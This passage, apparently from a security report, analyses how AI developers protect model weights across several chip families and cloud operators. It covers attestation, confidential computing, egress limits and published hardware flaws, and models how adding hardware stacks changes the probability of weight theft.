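RAND's follow-up report *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design with one-way data links and formally verified components, and recommends this design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The design requires fixed software, which would be hard to combine with chip families whose kernels change every week. Another follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), defines five similar levels for protecting a developer's know-how, which is harder to guard than weights because a short conversation can give some of it away.

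### What the developers have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all published frameworks that require more security as models become more capable. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 security controls that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. They include two-person approval for access to the weights, a list of permitted software and early limits on outbound data. The controls mainly target sophisticated non-state attackers, and Anthropic's policy at the time did not require them to stop sophisticated insiders.

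OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires stronger security for models whose capabilities it rates High, and protection during development for those it rates Critical. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses RAND's security levels directly. For example, it recommends SL2 for a model that could help people make biological weapons and SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research.

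None of these 2025 documents sets separate requirements for Nvidia GPUs, TPUs or Trainium. Their promises are strict in principle, because they apply wherever the weights are, including on new chips. But outsiders can't tell from these promises whether a developer's newest fleet is as secure as its oldest. The companies also revise their frameworks, sometimes heavily, so a commitment from 2025 may not describe what they do now.

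### Encryption and key release

A developer encrypts the weight files before storing them. Usually one key encrypts the files and a second key, which never leaves a key server, encrypts the first. A thief who copies the files can't decrypt them unless the key server decrypts the first key. This works the same way for every chip family, because storing the files doesn't depend on what is in them.

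The encrypted files still need protection. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, points out that a thief may keep the files and wait for a chance to get the key. The paper describes how a developer could serve a model on a cloud operator's machines without the operator seeing the weights. Anthropic presented the work as a way to improve the security of its weights and its users' data. The paper is a reference design, so it doesn't show which protections Anthropic's own fleets have.

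In this design, the key server releases the key only after attestation, a check of a signed statement from the hardware about the software it is running:

1. The serving machine starts a protected environment, and the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software in it.
2. The environment creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a document containing the fingerprint and the public key.
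3. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with its list of approved software.
4. If they match, the key server encrypts the key for the weights with the public key and sends it to the environment.
5. The environment decrypts it with the private key, which nobody else has, and then decrypts the weights.

Where the key server runs also matters. The cloud operator's own key service is the most convenient choice, but an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account can then change the release rules and decrypt the weights without breaking into any accelerator. The developer can avoid this by running a key server on its own machines, though it then has to build the server securely and make sure it checks attestation documents correctly.

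A third option is to run the key server inside the protected environment, so the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require this. Doing so is difficult on some cloud systems because their protected environments have no permanent storage.

Developers also have to withdraw their approval of old software, because if an approved version turns out to have a flaw, an attacker may be able to start that version, pass the check and get at the weights. Each chip family adds to this work, with its own software versions to track and its own form of evidence for the key server to check.

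### Confidential computing on the host and the accelerator

After the machine has decrypted the weights, confidential computing has to keep other software and the operator's staff from reading them. On the host, the CPU provides most of this protection. Intel calls its version TDX and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP, while Amazon uses its own Nitro hardware. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that newer systems protect a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares hardware with others. Developers therefore no longer need to rewrite their programs to use confidential computing.

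The host of an Nvidia GPU can have an Intel or an AMD CPU, so host protection depends more on the CPU than on the accelerator. A developer can have two kinds of host protection with one chip family, or the same kind with two families.

The weights spend most of their time in the accelerators' memory, so protecting the host is not enough. A paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describes two ways to protect the weights there. One is to use accelerators with their own protection, such as Nvidia's H100, which receive encrypted weights, decrypt them internally and switch off debugging functions that could expose their memory.

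If an accelerator lacks these functions, the developer can attach it to the host's protected environment, and the hardware stops other software from accessing the accelerator. The simplest version treats the whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, as protected. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this method isn't fully secure, because the weights travel from the host to the accelerator unencrypted.

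Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs have their own protection, but according to Thiergart and colleagues, the chips rely on the host CPU's protected environment to isolate their memory and verify code. If an attacker defeats the CPU's protection, the GPU's may fail too. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that enforce their own isolation even when an attacker controls the host. They consider Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, a promising example.

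The connections between accelerators also need protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic don't cover them in their design, but Thiergart and colleagues require encryption for all data that passes between chips.

Protecting the weights takes more than switching on a chip's confidential mode. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, describes a private chat service built on an H100 with an AMD host. The group found no ready-made software for protecting messages all the way from the user's computer to the GPU, so it wrote its own. A developer that wants to protect its weights has a similar task.

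### Keeping the operator out of the host

Cloud operators traditionally had extensive access to the machines they rented out, and Amazon designed Nitro to remove that access. In the 2025 talk *Innovating with AWS Confidential Computing*, Amazon's engineers said that Nitro uses special chips and a small hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines, to give operators no access by default. In 2026 Amazon added the Nitro Isolation Engine. AWS says it is the only part of the system that controls access to customers' data and is small enough to be formally verified.

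Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of the system has certain properties in every possible state. This is much stronger evidence than ordinary testing, which covers only some states. But the proof covers the separation of virtual machines on the host, so it doesn't show that a Trainium chip's memory or firmware is secure.

Google's equivalent, Titanium, combines a security chip called Titan with protected environments that help isolate customers' workloads from Google's own administrators, according to Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*.

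These protections depend on the operator rather than the chip family. A developer that moves from Trainium to Nvidia GPUs within Amazon's cloud can keep Nitro. If it moves from Nvidia GPUs at Amazon to the same GPUs at a smaller cloud, it has to reassess the host's protection.

Operators also keep some control from outside the machine, since they need to start, stop and reconfigure it. AWS says it authenticates and logs every such command. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders can't easily check whether an operator restricts its staff, and mention an independent review of Nitro as a rare example of such a check. The security firm NCC Group did that review in 2023, before Amazon introduced attestation for its accelerators.

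### Limits on outbound data

Large models take time to copy, which is a security advantage. A developer can install network hardware that limits how much data can leave the machines holding the weights, even if an attacker fully controls the machines' software.

In an invented example, a small site produces 100,000 tokens a second at four bytes of text each, so its answers take up 0.4 megabytes a second. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1,500 gigabytes at half a byte per weight. If the site limits outgoing data to exactly the rate its answers need, a thief needs at least 43 days to get the weights out. A larger site producing 10 million tokens a second needs a limit 100 times as high, so a thief could get them out in about ten hours.

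This may partly explain why RAND's experts disagreed about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful, while others thought they would not work or would severely disrupt legitimate use. Thiergart and colleagues propose "weight enclaves", isolated networks that are each confined to a single facility and have their own limit. They also suggest removing the model's hidden reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, which would allow a lower limit.

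If the developer in the example divides the large site into 100 enclaves, a thief inside one of them again needs 43 days to steal the model. But a thief who has broken into four enclaves can take a different quarter of the model from each and finish in 11 days. This works even if each enclave runs a different chip family, because the thief can convert the parts to one format later. The developer should therefore watch for unusual traffic across all its fleets together.

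The limit works the same way on every chip family because it is enforced at the edge of the network. But a faster chip produces more tokens, so the developer has to recalculate the limit when it replaces the hardware. The developer also has to check for connections that bypass the limit, such as a separate network for maintenance.

### Restricted access for staff

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, and others thought this unnecessary or impractical. RAND's compromise lets people work with the model through restricted interfaces, so they can run it but not copy it. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues want thorough background checks and two authorized people for critical operations.

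A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A developer that does this should stop before addressing differences between TPUs and GPUs.

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a much stricter system, which runs Gemini models on sensitive data from users' phones. Nobody can open a command line on its TPU servers, even in an emergency. Four chip families would normally require at least four on-call teams. Under this rule, those teams would not need access to the weights, but they would need other ways to investigate faults such as Anthropic's TPU compiler fault of 2025.

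The rules for staff can be the same for every chip family. But the accounts, debugging tools and vendor contacts differ between families, so the developer has to check on each one that nobody can get around the rules.

### Approved software only

Attestation checks a machine's software when the machine requests the key, so a developer also needs to prevent anyone from adding other software later. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues require accelerators to run only signed code, including firmware and every kernel.

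Even if every kernel is signed, an attacker who controls the order in which kernels run could combine individually harmless ones to get the weights out. For example, one kernel might copy data to a buffer and another might send the buffer's contents to the host. One remedy is for the accelerator's firmware to accept only approved sequences of operations. Another is to combine many operations into a few large kernels and verify that these can't leak data, even in combination.

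Both remedies depend heavily on the chip family. The sequence of operations differs on each family, and engineers have to verify each family's kernels separately. AI agents that rewrite kernels every few days would add to this work, so a developer should sign only the versions it wants to deploy.

### How the four families compare

The table below compares the protections that depend on the hardware or the operator. "Partial" means a protection has a known gap or covers only part of the system. "To check" means a protection may or may not exist, and a developer should ask the vendor about the exact chip and cloud.

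| Protection | Nvidia GPUs | TPUs | Trainium | AMD Instinct GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host memory protected from the operator | Available with suitable hosts | Available | Available through Nitro | Available with suitable hosts |
| Accelerator memory protected from the host | Partial: Blackwell relies on the host CPU | Partial: an alternative that Google calls comparable | To check | To check |
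| Attestation before key release | Available | Partial: mostly within Google | Partial: covers the virtual machine | Partial: covers the host |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Available from Blackwell, according to Nvidia | Partial: between servers | To check: a goal since 2024 | To check |
| Approved software only | Partial: Blackwell relies on the host CPU | Available in Google's own service | Partial: checked before key release | To check |
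| Protection against physical attacks | Absent: outside the threat model | Partial: some hardening | To check | To check |

#### Nvidia GPUs

Nvidia has the longest public record of confidential computing on the accelerator itself. Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* lists confidential GPUs as generally available. In July 2026, Google Cloud also offered a preview of confidential machines with Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell cards, according to *Google Cloud Expands Confidential Computing for AI Workloads Globally* (2026). These cards differ from the Blackwell chips in the racks that serve the largest models, so a developer can't assume that the same protection works at the same speed on those chips.

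Some customers with strict requirements for their users' data already rely on such systems. Google Cloud (2026) announced that it had worked with Apple, Intel and Nvidia to run Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes iPhone users' requests, on Google's machines. This is a good sign for the technology, but a system that protects users' data doesn't automatically protect the weights to the same standard.

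Nvidia sells chips to many operators, and some may not have turned on the feature. A developer that rents Nvidia GPUs from four companies has to check all four.

#### TPUs

Google extended its Titanium security to TPUs with the sixth generation, Trillium. Google says the hardened TPU servers run only attested software and, by default, no data may leave them. The CPU servers in the same system use AMD's confidential computing. For the TPUs, Google claims only "privacy and security properties comparable to" those of a typical protected environment, rather than an actual one.

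Google made these claims about its own service, where it owns both the model and the machines. Anthropic would want protection from Google's staff too, so Anthropic would itself need to verify the attestation. Google said in 2025 that it did most of this checking internally and planned to let outside experts inspect more of it. Google's confidential TPU 8tx may give customers more control.

#### Trainium

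Amazon set three goals for AI security in April 2024, according to AWSInsider (2024). The operator should have no access to customers' weights, customers should be able to keep the weights from their own staff, and all externally accessible links between accelerators should be encrypted. Amazon addressed the first goal with Nitro.

The second became easier to meet in 2025, when Amazon extended attestation to virtual machines with GPUs and other AI accelerators. Customers can now build an approved machine image and have Amazon's key service release a key only to machines that run it. This resembles the method that treats the whole virtual machine as protected. The public descriptions of Nitro are clearest about the host. For example, Amazon says it always encrypts the memory of virtual machines on its newer CPUs, but that statement doesn't cover the Trainium chip's own memory.

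#### AMD Instinct GPUs

AMD's host CPUs have had confidential computing for years, and both Google's TPU service and the Stanford prototype with an Nvidia GPU use it. AMD's strong reputation in this field therefore applies to its CPUs. A developer that adds Instinct GPUs should ask about the protections of the MI355X and the MI455X separately.

### Independent reviews and the trust that remains

Most entries in the table are based on vendors' own statements. The main exceptions are the Nitro review and a review of Google's TPU service. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports the TPU review, which NCC Group did at Google's request. Ten consultants spent 100 working days on that review, including 15 on the public report.

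The consultants examined the hardened TPU servers as part of a 21-day review of the whole architecture. They left out AMD's confidential computing platform and spent more time on the encrypted connections and selected software. They found several faults, including ways to overload parts of the system and a timing weakness that might reveal who had sent a request. They judged the timing weakness unlikely to be exploited. Google said it was working on the findings.

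Anderson and colleagues concluded that the system gives users strong protection from malicious insiders at Google, but not from Google as a whole. Google designs the chips and runs the central software that decides which servers to trust, so the company could give itself access. The reviewers considered this unavoidable, because the chip has to work with readable data and someone has to build it.

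For a developer like Anthropic, it therefore matters whether the same company designs the chip and operates the machine. Google does both for TPUs in its own cloud, and Amazon does both for Trainium. Microsoft can't easily forge the attestation for the Nvidia GPUs it operates, because Nvidia and the maker of the host CPU control the signing keys. TPUs in Oracle's cloud could offer a similar separation between designer and operator from 2027. This separation protects the weights less if the operator can physically attack the hardware.

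### Published flaws

Three published flaws show how protection can fail at different layers.

#### Container software

In July 2025, the security company Wiz reported a critical flaw, *NVIDIAScape*, in software that gives containers access to Nvidia GPUs. Containers are supposed to stay separate, but a malicious one could take control of the whole host and access other customers' data on it.

Nvidia fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of its Container Toolkit. The flaw affected only Nvidia's stack, so a developer that used only TPUs had nothing to patch. The danger was greatest on machines that several customers shared. A large developer that doesn't share its machines would be less exposed, because an attacker would first have to get a malicious container onto them.

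#### Leftover data in the accelerator

Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) found in *LeftoverLocals* that some GPUs did not clear a small, fast part of their memory between programs, so one program could read what another had left there. The researchers used this flaw to reconstruct a chatbot's answers on a consumer AMD card. GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination also had the flaw, but the Nvidia GPUs they tested did not.

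AMD responded by adding an operating mode that clears the memory, but administrators have to switch it on. Parts of the weights also pass through this memory, but a thief would have to collect a great many fragments and put them in order. The attack also requires the thief's program to run on the same GPU, so a developer that doesn't share its accelerators is at little risk.

#### Physical attacks on the host

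In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) used physical access to a server and equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from confidential computing environments on recent Intel and AMD hosts. With keys from an Intel host, they could also undermine the attestation of Nvidia's confidential GPUs and make an unprotected machine appear protected. A key server that trusted such a machine might send it the key to the weights.

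Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside the scope of these products' protections, and neither announced a fix. The weakness is in the host, so it could affect several chip families at once if a developer uses the same CPUs with them. Guards, locked racks and records of who opens a server are still necessary even where confidential computing works as intended. The operator is responsible for these measures, but is also one of the parties that confidential computing was meant to guard against.

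#### Why counting flaws is misleading

Nvidia's products may have more published flaws than Google's or Amazon's without being less secure. Many more people use them, and any researcher can buy an Nvidia GPU and take it apart. This is much harder with TPUs and Trainium chips, but outsiders will probably find more flaws in these chips as Google and Amazon sell more of them.

A published flaw can also improve security, since it usually leads to a repair. A chip family may have few reported flaws only because few people have looked for them, so a developer learns more from how quickly the vendor fixes flaws, and whether it warns customers beforehand, than from the number reported.

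### What carries over to a new family

A developer that already protects its weights well on one chip family can apply most of the same rules to a second, but it has to redo much of the checking.

| Control | What carries over | What the developer has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption in storage | Encrypted files, keys, access rules | The software that decrypts and loads the weights |
| Key release | The key server and its basic procedure | Checks of the new hardware's evidence, list of approved software |
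| Confidential computing | Host protection, if the CPU and cloud stay the same | Protection of the accelerator and its links |
| Outbound limits | Network equipment and monitoring | The size of the limit |
| Staff access | Background checks, approval by two people | Accounts, debugging tools, vendor access |
| Approved software | Signing keys and review procedure | Review and testing of drivers, firmware and kernels |

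Attestation is becoming easier to share between clouds. Google Cloud says that a protected workload on its machines can present its attestation result to Amazon's access control system and use keys stored with Amazon. Some developers leave the checking to a third party. Cohere, an AI developer, says in its *Confidential Computing Primer* that its encrypted service uses Intel Trust Authority to verify that the environment is genuine. A developer using Intel's service could keep one key server for several clouds, but would also have to trust that service.

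Even with a common format, someone still has to tell the key server which versions are safe. Suppose each stack has six components that the key server checks, such as the host's firmware, the driver and the serving software, and each gets an update every month. One stack requires 72 approvals a year, and four require 288. If the four stacks share two of the six components, the total falls to 216.

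The developer also has to withdraw the old versions after each update, test that the key server refuses them, and try to break into each stack. Testers who know Nvidia's drivers well may have little experience with Trainium's. Attackers may also lack that experience until they decide the weights are worth the time it takes to learn.

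## Whether more stacks make theft more likely

The argument that more chip families make theft of the weights more likely has four premises:

1. Every chip family a developer adds brings new ways to reach the weights.
2. A thief who succeeds on any one stack has the whole model.
3. The new ways in do not already exist on the developer's other stacks.
4. The developer has to divide its security effort among more stacks.

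Each of these has exceptions, and a developer can do something about each one. They also depend on how one counts stacks, because chip families are only part of the count.

### What counts as a separate stack

A useful test of whether two groups of machines are separate stacks is how much work an attacker who has broken into one would have to repeat to break into the other. They are nearly one stack if the same flaw or stolen account opens both, and two if the attacker has to start again. Most real cases fall in between, because the groups share some layers.

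Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs in Amazon's cloud are two stacks, but they share some weaknesses. An attacker who bribed a technician or found a hole in the Nitro system might reach both, though a flaw in the Trainium driver wouldn't help against the Nvidia GPUs. Because of this overlap, the second stack probably adds less risk than one at another company would.

Nvidia GPUs at Microsoft, SpaceX, Lambda and Nscale are the reverse case. All four operators depend on Nvidia's driver, so one flaw in it could expose them all, and some risk would remain until the slowest had installed the fix. But a developer that uses all four still has four stacks, because each company hires its own technicians, guards its own buildings and sets up its own hosts. An administrator's password from Lambda, for example, should be useless at Microsoft.

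Two generations of one chip family are harder to classify. AMD's MI355X and MI455X need different kernels, but if they are in the same data centre, they share staff, accounts and much of their software. It makes sense to count them as one stack unless their protections differ, for example because AMD has stopped updating the older chip's firmware.

| Groups of machines | What they share | What differs | Stacks |
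|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium and Nvidia GPUs at Amazon | Operator, buildings, host protection | Firmware, driver, runtime, kernels, specialists | Two |
| Nvidia GPUs at Microsoft, SpaceX, Lambda and Nscale | Driver, runtime, kernels | Operators, buildings, hosts, technicians | Four |
| AMD's MI355X and MI455X in one data centre | Operator, buildings, much of the software | Kernels, possibly the chips' protections | Usually one |

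By this count, adding operators can increase the number of stacks as much as adding chip families does. A developer that starts with Nvidia GPUs at Microsoft gets three more stacks if it also uses Nvidia GPUs at SpaceX, Lambda and Nscale. It also gets three more if it instead adds TPUs at Google, Trainium at Amazon and AMD GPUs at one operator. Anthropic is adding both operators and chip families. Its agreements cover four chip families and at least eight combinations of chip family and operator, although some of the machines won't arrive until 2027 and Anthropic has not said which models will run where.

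Machines used for research on a finished model also hold its weights, so a developer that stops serving customers on a chip family but keeps using it for that research still has to defend that stack.

Some machines will also have an owner who is neither the designer nor the operator. According to UA.News, banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. The owner needs no access while the machines are running. But if Anthropic stopped paying, the owner could sell the machines, and someone would first have to make sure no weights remained on their disks.

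### New ways in

Some published flaws affect one chip family and not another. The container flaw that Wiz found in 2025, for example, affected only Nvidia's stack. A new family will almost certainly bring some flaws of its own, but an attacker must also be able to reach them. A flaw in an accelerator's driver usually helps only someone who can already run programs on the host.

As an invented example, suppose an attacker has a 5% chance each year of getting onto the hosts of one fleet, and then a 20% chance of finding a flaw in that chip family's software that leads to the weights. The chance of theft by this route is 20% of 5%, or 1% a year. If the developer halves the chance of getting onto the hosts, the risk falls to 0.5%, even if the chip's software doesn't improve. The measures that keep attackers off the hosts, such as a list of permitted programs, are much the same for every chip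 family.

A new operator may give attackers more ways in than a new chip does, because its staff can touch the machines and its administrators can restart them. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes an attack that came through an outside operator. On 23 October 2026, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted development machines for Fireworks, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. The next day they used the provider to reach those machines, ran their own program there and obtained datasets, invoices and internal data. Nothing in the article suggests that the kind of chip mattered.

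### Flaws that every stack shares

A flaw shared by every chip family exposes the weights whichever ones the developer uses, so adding or dropping a family doesn't affect this risk.

Serving software can contain a flaw that lets an attacker run code on the server. In November 2026, an attacker exploited such a flaw in the open-source program SGLang at NEAR AI, a company that offers confidential AI services, according to The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026). The attacker downloaded the account details of about 100 users and could have seen users' requests, including confidential ones, as the server processed them. NEAR AI explained that confidential computing keeps out the operator and the host but doesn't protect against a flaw in the software inside the protected environment.

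The report mentions no theft of weights. But serving software has to handle the weights as well as the requests, so an attacker who controls it may be able to read both. A developer that uses SGLang on both Nvidia and AMD GPUs has the same flaw on both, and is barely more exposed than one that uses it only on Nvidia GPUs.

Stolen accounts are another shared weakness. Earlier in October, attackers had used Fireworks' internal credentials to get into customers' accounts, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*.

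Most of the threats Anthropic names in its prospectus are of this kind. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* mentions state-sponsored hackers, insiders, people who apply for jobs under a false identity, and employees pressured into handing over information. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A spy among them with access to the master checkpoints would not need to know anything about TPUs to steal the weights.

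The number of chip families does affect shared flaws somewhat, however, because each family's specialists add accounts that can be stolen and people who can be bribed, unless they work with random weights instead of the real ones.

### One theft is enough

NEAR AI revoked the passwords and keys that its attacker might have seen, but a developer can't revoke stolen weights. Anyone with a complete copy can make more, so fixing the flaw afterwards protects only the next model.

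*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) uses the engineering term "series system" for a group of servers that an attacker can subvert by penetrating any one of them. Several fleets that hold the same weights form such a system, even if each fleet stores them in a different format.

The developer can still decide which models run on which stack. If it serves its most capable model on three stacks and only a small one on the fourth, a thief who breaks into the fourth gets only the small model. The developer could run only small models on a new chip family until it has tested that family's protections. The drawback is that the fourth stack can't help when demand for the most capable model rises.

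Splitting the two phases of serving between different chips, as Amazon does with the Trainium3SR, has no such benefit, because each group of chips still holds a complete copy of the weights.

### The probability of a theft

A simple formula combines shared flaws and stack-specific flaws, which exist only because one particular stack is in use. Let c be the probability that someone steals the weights through a shared flaw within a year, s the probability of a theft through the specific flaws of any one stack, and n the number of stacks:

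theft probability = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − s)^n

The weights stay secret only if every route to stealing them fails. If c is the chance of a theft during the year through a flaw the stacks share, and s is the chance of one through flaws specific to a given stack, then the chance of no theft that year with n stacks is (1 − c)(1 − s)^n, provided the events are independent.

Take c = 2% and s = 1%, both invented. With one stack, the chance of no theft is 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.9702, so the probability of a theft is 2.98%. With four stacks, it is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99^4, or 5.86%. The risk roughly doubles instead of quadrupling because the shared flaws contribute two percentage points in both cases. The result depends heavily on which kind of flaw is more dangerous:

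| Shared flaws (c) | Specific flaws per stack (s) | One stack | Four stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 2.98% | 5.86% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 2.10% | 2.39% |
| 0.2% | 1% | 1.20% | 4.13% |
| 2% | 0% | 2% | 2% |

If all the risk comes from flaws that the stacks share, as in the last row, the number of stacks makes no difference. If flaws specific to one stack dominate, running four stacks is more than three times as risky as running one. No developer has published estimates of the risk from either kind of flaw.

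The differences grow over time. If the yearly risk stays the same, the chance of at least one theft in five years is 14% at 2.98% a year and 26% at 5.86% a year. The developer will replace its models during those five years, so a theft in the fifth year would be of a different model than one in the first.

#### Whether probabilities make sense here

Littlewood and Strigini argue that the time until the first successful intrusion is random from the system owner's point of view, even though the attacker acts deliberately. This is because the attacker is uncertain about the system and the owner is uncertain about the attacker. They are replying to some security experts who object that deliberate attacks shouldn't be treated like the failure of a light bulb.

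They admit that extrapolating from past data is close to impossible for one-off attacks by hostile governments. A developer can't use the formula to establish that its risk is 5.86%, but can use it to see which numbers matter. The formula also shows that a fourth stack adds almost no risk if flaws specific to it are rare compared with shared flaws.

#### Whether the flaws are independent

The assumption that stacks fail independently is probably false. Littlewood and Strigini consider claims of independent failure "rarely (if ever) correct", and experiments have found that different versions of a program tend to fail on the same inputs. Two stacks may similarly be weak at the same time, for example because one overworked team maintains both.

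This error is fairly harmless for theft. Suppose two stacks each have a 1% chance of a theft. The chance of at least one theft is 1.99% if the thefts are independent, 1% if they always happen together, and 2% if they never do. The chance of at least one theft can't exceed the sum of the separate risks, which is 2% + 4 × 1% = 6% with the invented figures for four stacks. The formula's 5.86% is close to this maximum, so it is more likely to overstate the risk than to understate it.

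The estimate is much more likely to be off because the value of s or c is wrong. For example, if the extra accounts for three more chip families raise c from 2% to 2.5%, the risk with four stacks is 6.34%.

### Dividing the security effort

We have assumed so far that each stack is as secure as a single stack would be. That requires the developer to spend more on security whenever it adds a stack. If it instead divides the same effort equally among four stacks, each gets a quarter of it.

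If a quarter of the effort means four times the risk, s rises from 1% to 4%. The probability of a theft with four stacks is then 1 − 0.98 × 0.96^4, or 16.8%. This is nearly three times the probability with undiluted effort and more than five times the probability with one stack.

That may be too pessimistic, because security work usually finds the worst flaws in the first hours. If a quarter of the effort only doubles the risk to 2% per stack, the result is 9.6%. Some work also benefits all stacks at once, such as protecting the shared storage and accounts, which takes about the same effort with four chip families as with one.

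A shortage of specialists or time is more likely to force Anthropic to divide its effort than a shortage of money. Few security specialists know the firmware of a Trainium chip or TPU, and some of them work for Amazon or Google. A developer that is short of chips will also want to use a new fleet on the day it arrives, even if testing isn't finished. Anthropic had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi.

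New stacks are therefore likely to be weaker at first. Suppose three established stacks have a specific risk of 1% each and a new one has 3%. The total is 7.8%. If the developer makes the new stack as secure as the others, the total falls to 5.9%. Eliminating all the specific flaws of one established stack instead, which is surely much harder, would reduce the total only to 6.8%.

### An attacker who looks for the weakest stack

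The formula gives each stack a fixed risk, as if attackers tried every stack. But a state that badly wants the weights could spend a year studying all the stacks and then attack the easiest one. It can learn a lot without breaking in, by reading job advertisements, buying Nvidia and AMD GPUs to practise on, and renting Trainium through a front company.

In another invented example, breaking into a stack costs between $10 million and $50 million, with every amount in this range equally likely. One stack costs $30 million to break into on average, but the cheapest of four costs $18 million on average, even though the developer protects each of them as well as it would protect a single stack.

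Now suppose the attacker has $15 million. The chance that the attacker can afford to breach a single stack is 12.5%. With four stacks, the chance that the attacker can afford to breach at least one is 41%. But if the attacker can't tell which stack is cheapest to breach and can afford only one attempt, the chance of success remains 12.5% however many stacks there are. The additional stacks are so dangerous because the attacker can compare them. A developer therefore gains some protection by not disclosing which stacks hold which models and how it protects them, though it shouldn't rely on this secrecy for years.

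A patient attacker can also fail on one stack and try the next. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, an attacker who tries all four stacks succeeds 34% of the time. If the developer notices half of the failed attempts and each time shuts the attacker out of every stack, that chance falls to 17%. Monitoring that covers all the fleets helps more as the number of fleets grows, but alarms from all four operators must reach the same people quickly.

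### The case for diversity

Computer scientists have long argued that using several different systems makes people safer. The best-known version of this argument is in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a paper for the Computer & Communications Industry Association about Microsoft's dominance. As *Monopolies and security* summarizes the argument, when one system is vulnerable, all are. *CyberInsecurity* called on society to "break the monoculture" (quoted in *The Cost of Principle*, 2003). In the magazine debate that followed, *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (Geer, 2003) compared software to farming, where fields with a single crop need more and more fertilizer and energy.

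The argument that monocultures are dangerous is mainly about losing every computer at once rather than about theft, so it doesn't readily extend to a developer with only Nvidia GPUs. If 1,000 computers all use one operating system, and each year there is a 1% chance that a worm destroys every computer running it, an average of 10 computers are lost per year. If the owners divide the computers equally among four operating systems, each with the same 1% risk, the average is still 10, but losing all 1,000 at once becomes extremely unlikely because four worms would have to strike in the same year.

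If all 1,000 computers hold the same secret, diversity instead raises the chance of losing it from 1% to 3.9%, because a worm that steals the secret from any 250 of them does as much damage as one that steals it from all 1,000.

#### Availability and secrecy

Availability means that the service keeps working, and it needs only one healthy fleet. Secrecy needs all of them. With a 1% chance per fleet of a flaw that stops the service, and a separate 1% chance of a flaw that exposes the weights, the same four fleets are far better than one in one respect and worse in the other:

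| | One chip family | Four chip families |
|---|---|---|
| The whole service stops | 1% | 0.000001% |
| Someone steals the weights | 1% | 3.9% |

The tiny number is unrealistic because it assumes the fleets fail completely independently. A fault in shared routing software or a stolen administrator account could stop all four. The assumption matters here, unlike in the theft calculation. Littlewood and Strigini note that if two programs each fail once in 1,000 uses and are independent, both will fail together only once in a million, and that real pairs fail together much more often. But the pairs in these experiments were still much more reliable on average than single programs.

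Their example of the internet's 13 root servers, which help computers find websites by name, shows why the type of attack matters. If an attacker has to guess a separate password for each server, attacking all 13 takes 13 times the work. If all 13 have the same back door, it takes hardly more work than attacking one. If corrupting any one server is enough to deceive all users, having 13 is no protection. Stealing a model's weights is like this last case, because the thief needs to breach only one stack, and each added stack is another target to choose from.

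#### Taking a fleet offline

Using several chip families can still help keep the weights secret when a developer learns of a serious flaw before a fix is available. A developer with one chip family has to keep using the flawed machines or stop its service. NEAR AI paused access to its cloud during its investigation. A developer with four families can delete the weights from the affected fleet, refuse to release keys to it, and serve customers from the other three.

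Suppose researchers find one serious flaw a year in each chip family, and each flaw takes 14 days to repair. A developer that has one family and keeps it running is exposed for 14 days a year. A developer with four families faces four flaws a year, but if it can empty the affected fleet within one day each time, it is exposed for at most four days. Its total exposure is shorter than the first developer's as long as it empties each fleet in less than three and a half days.

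Being able to empty a flawed fleet is the best security argument for a second chip family, but it requires spare chips. A company as short of chips as Anthropic will hesitate to switch off a quarter of its machines. If it keeps all four flawed fleets running until the repairs arrive, it is exposed for 56 days instead of 14. Emptying a fleet also doesn't protect against flaws that only the attacker knows about, or flaws in software that all the fleets use. The SGLang flaw would have been on NEAR AI's other servers too, and the company had to patch them all.

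#### Making the thief break several systems

Diversity is more useful for secrecy if a thief has to defeat several different systems to get anything. The developer can do this by splitting the key to the weights between two key servers with different hardware and software. If each server has a 1% chance of being breached and the breaches are independent, an attacker has a 0.01% chance of getting the whole key. Littlewood and Strigini mention "secret sharing", a family of methods for splitting a secret this way. But the serving machines need both halves to start, so the service depends on both key servers.

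In principle, a developer could also divide the model, with the first half of the layers on TPUs and the second half on Nvidia GPUs. A thief would then have to break into both systems to get all the weights. But every token would have to pass from one kind of chip to the other, which would be slow if they were in different data centres, and an outage of either would stop the service. Large developers buy several chip families to avoid depending on any one of them. A well-funded thief who stole only half the model might still save some of the cost of training the rest.

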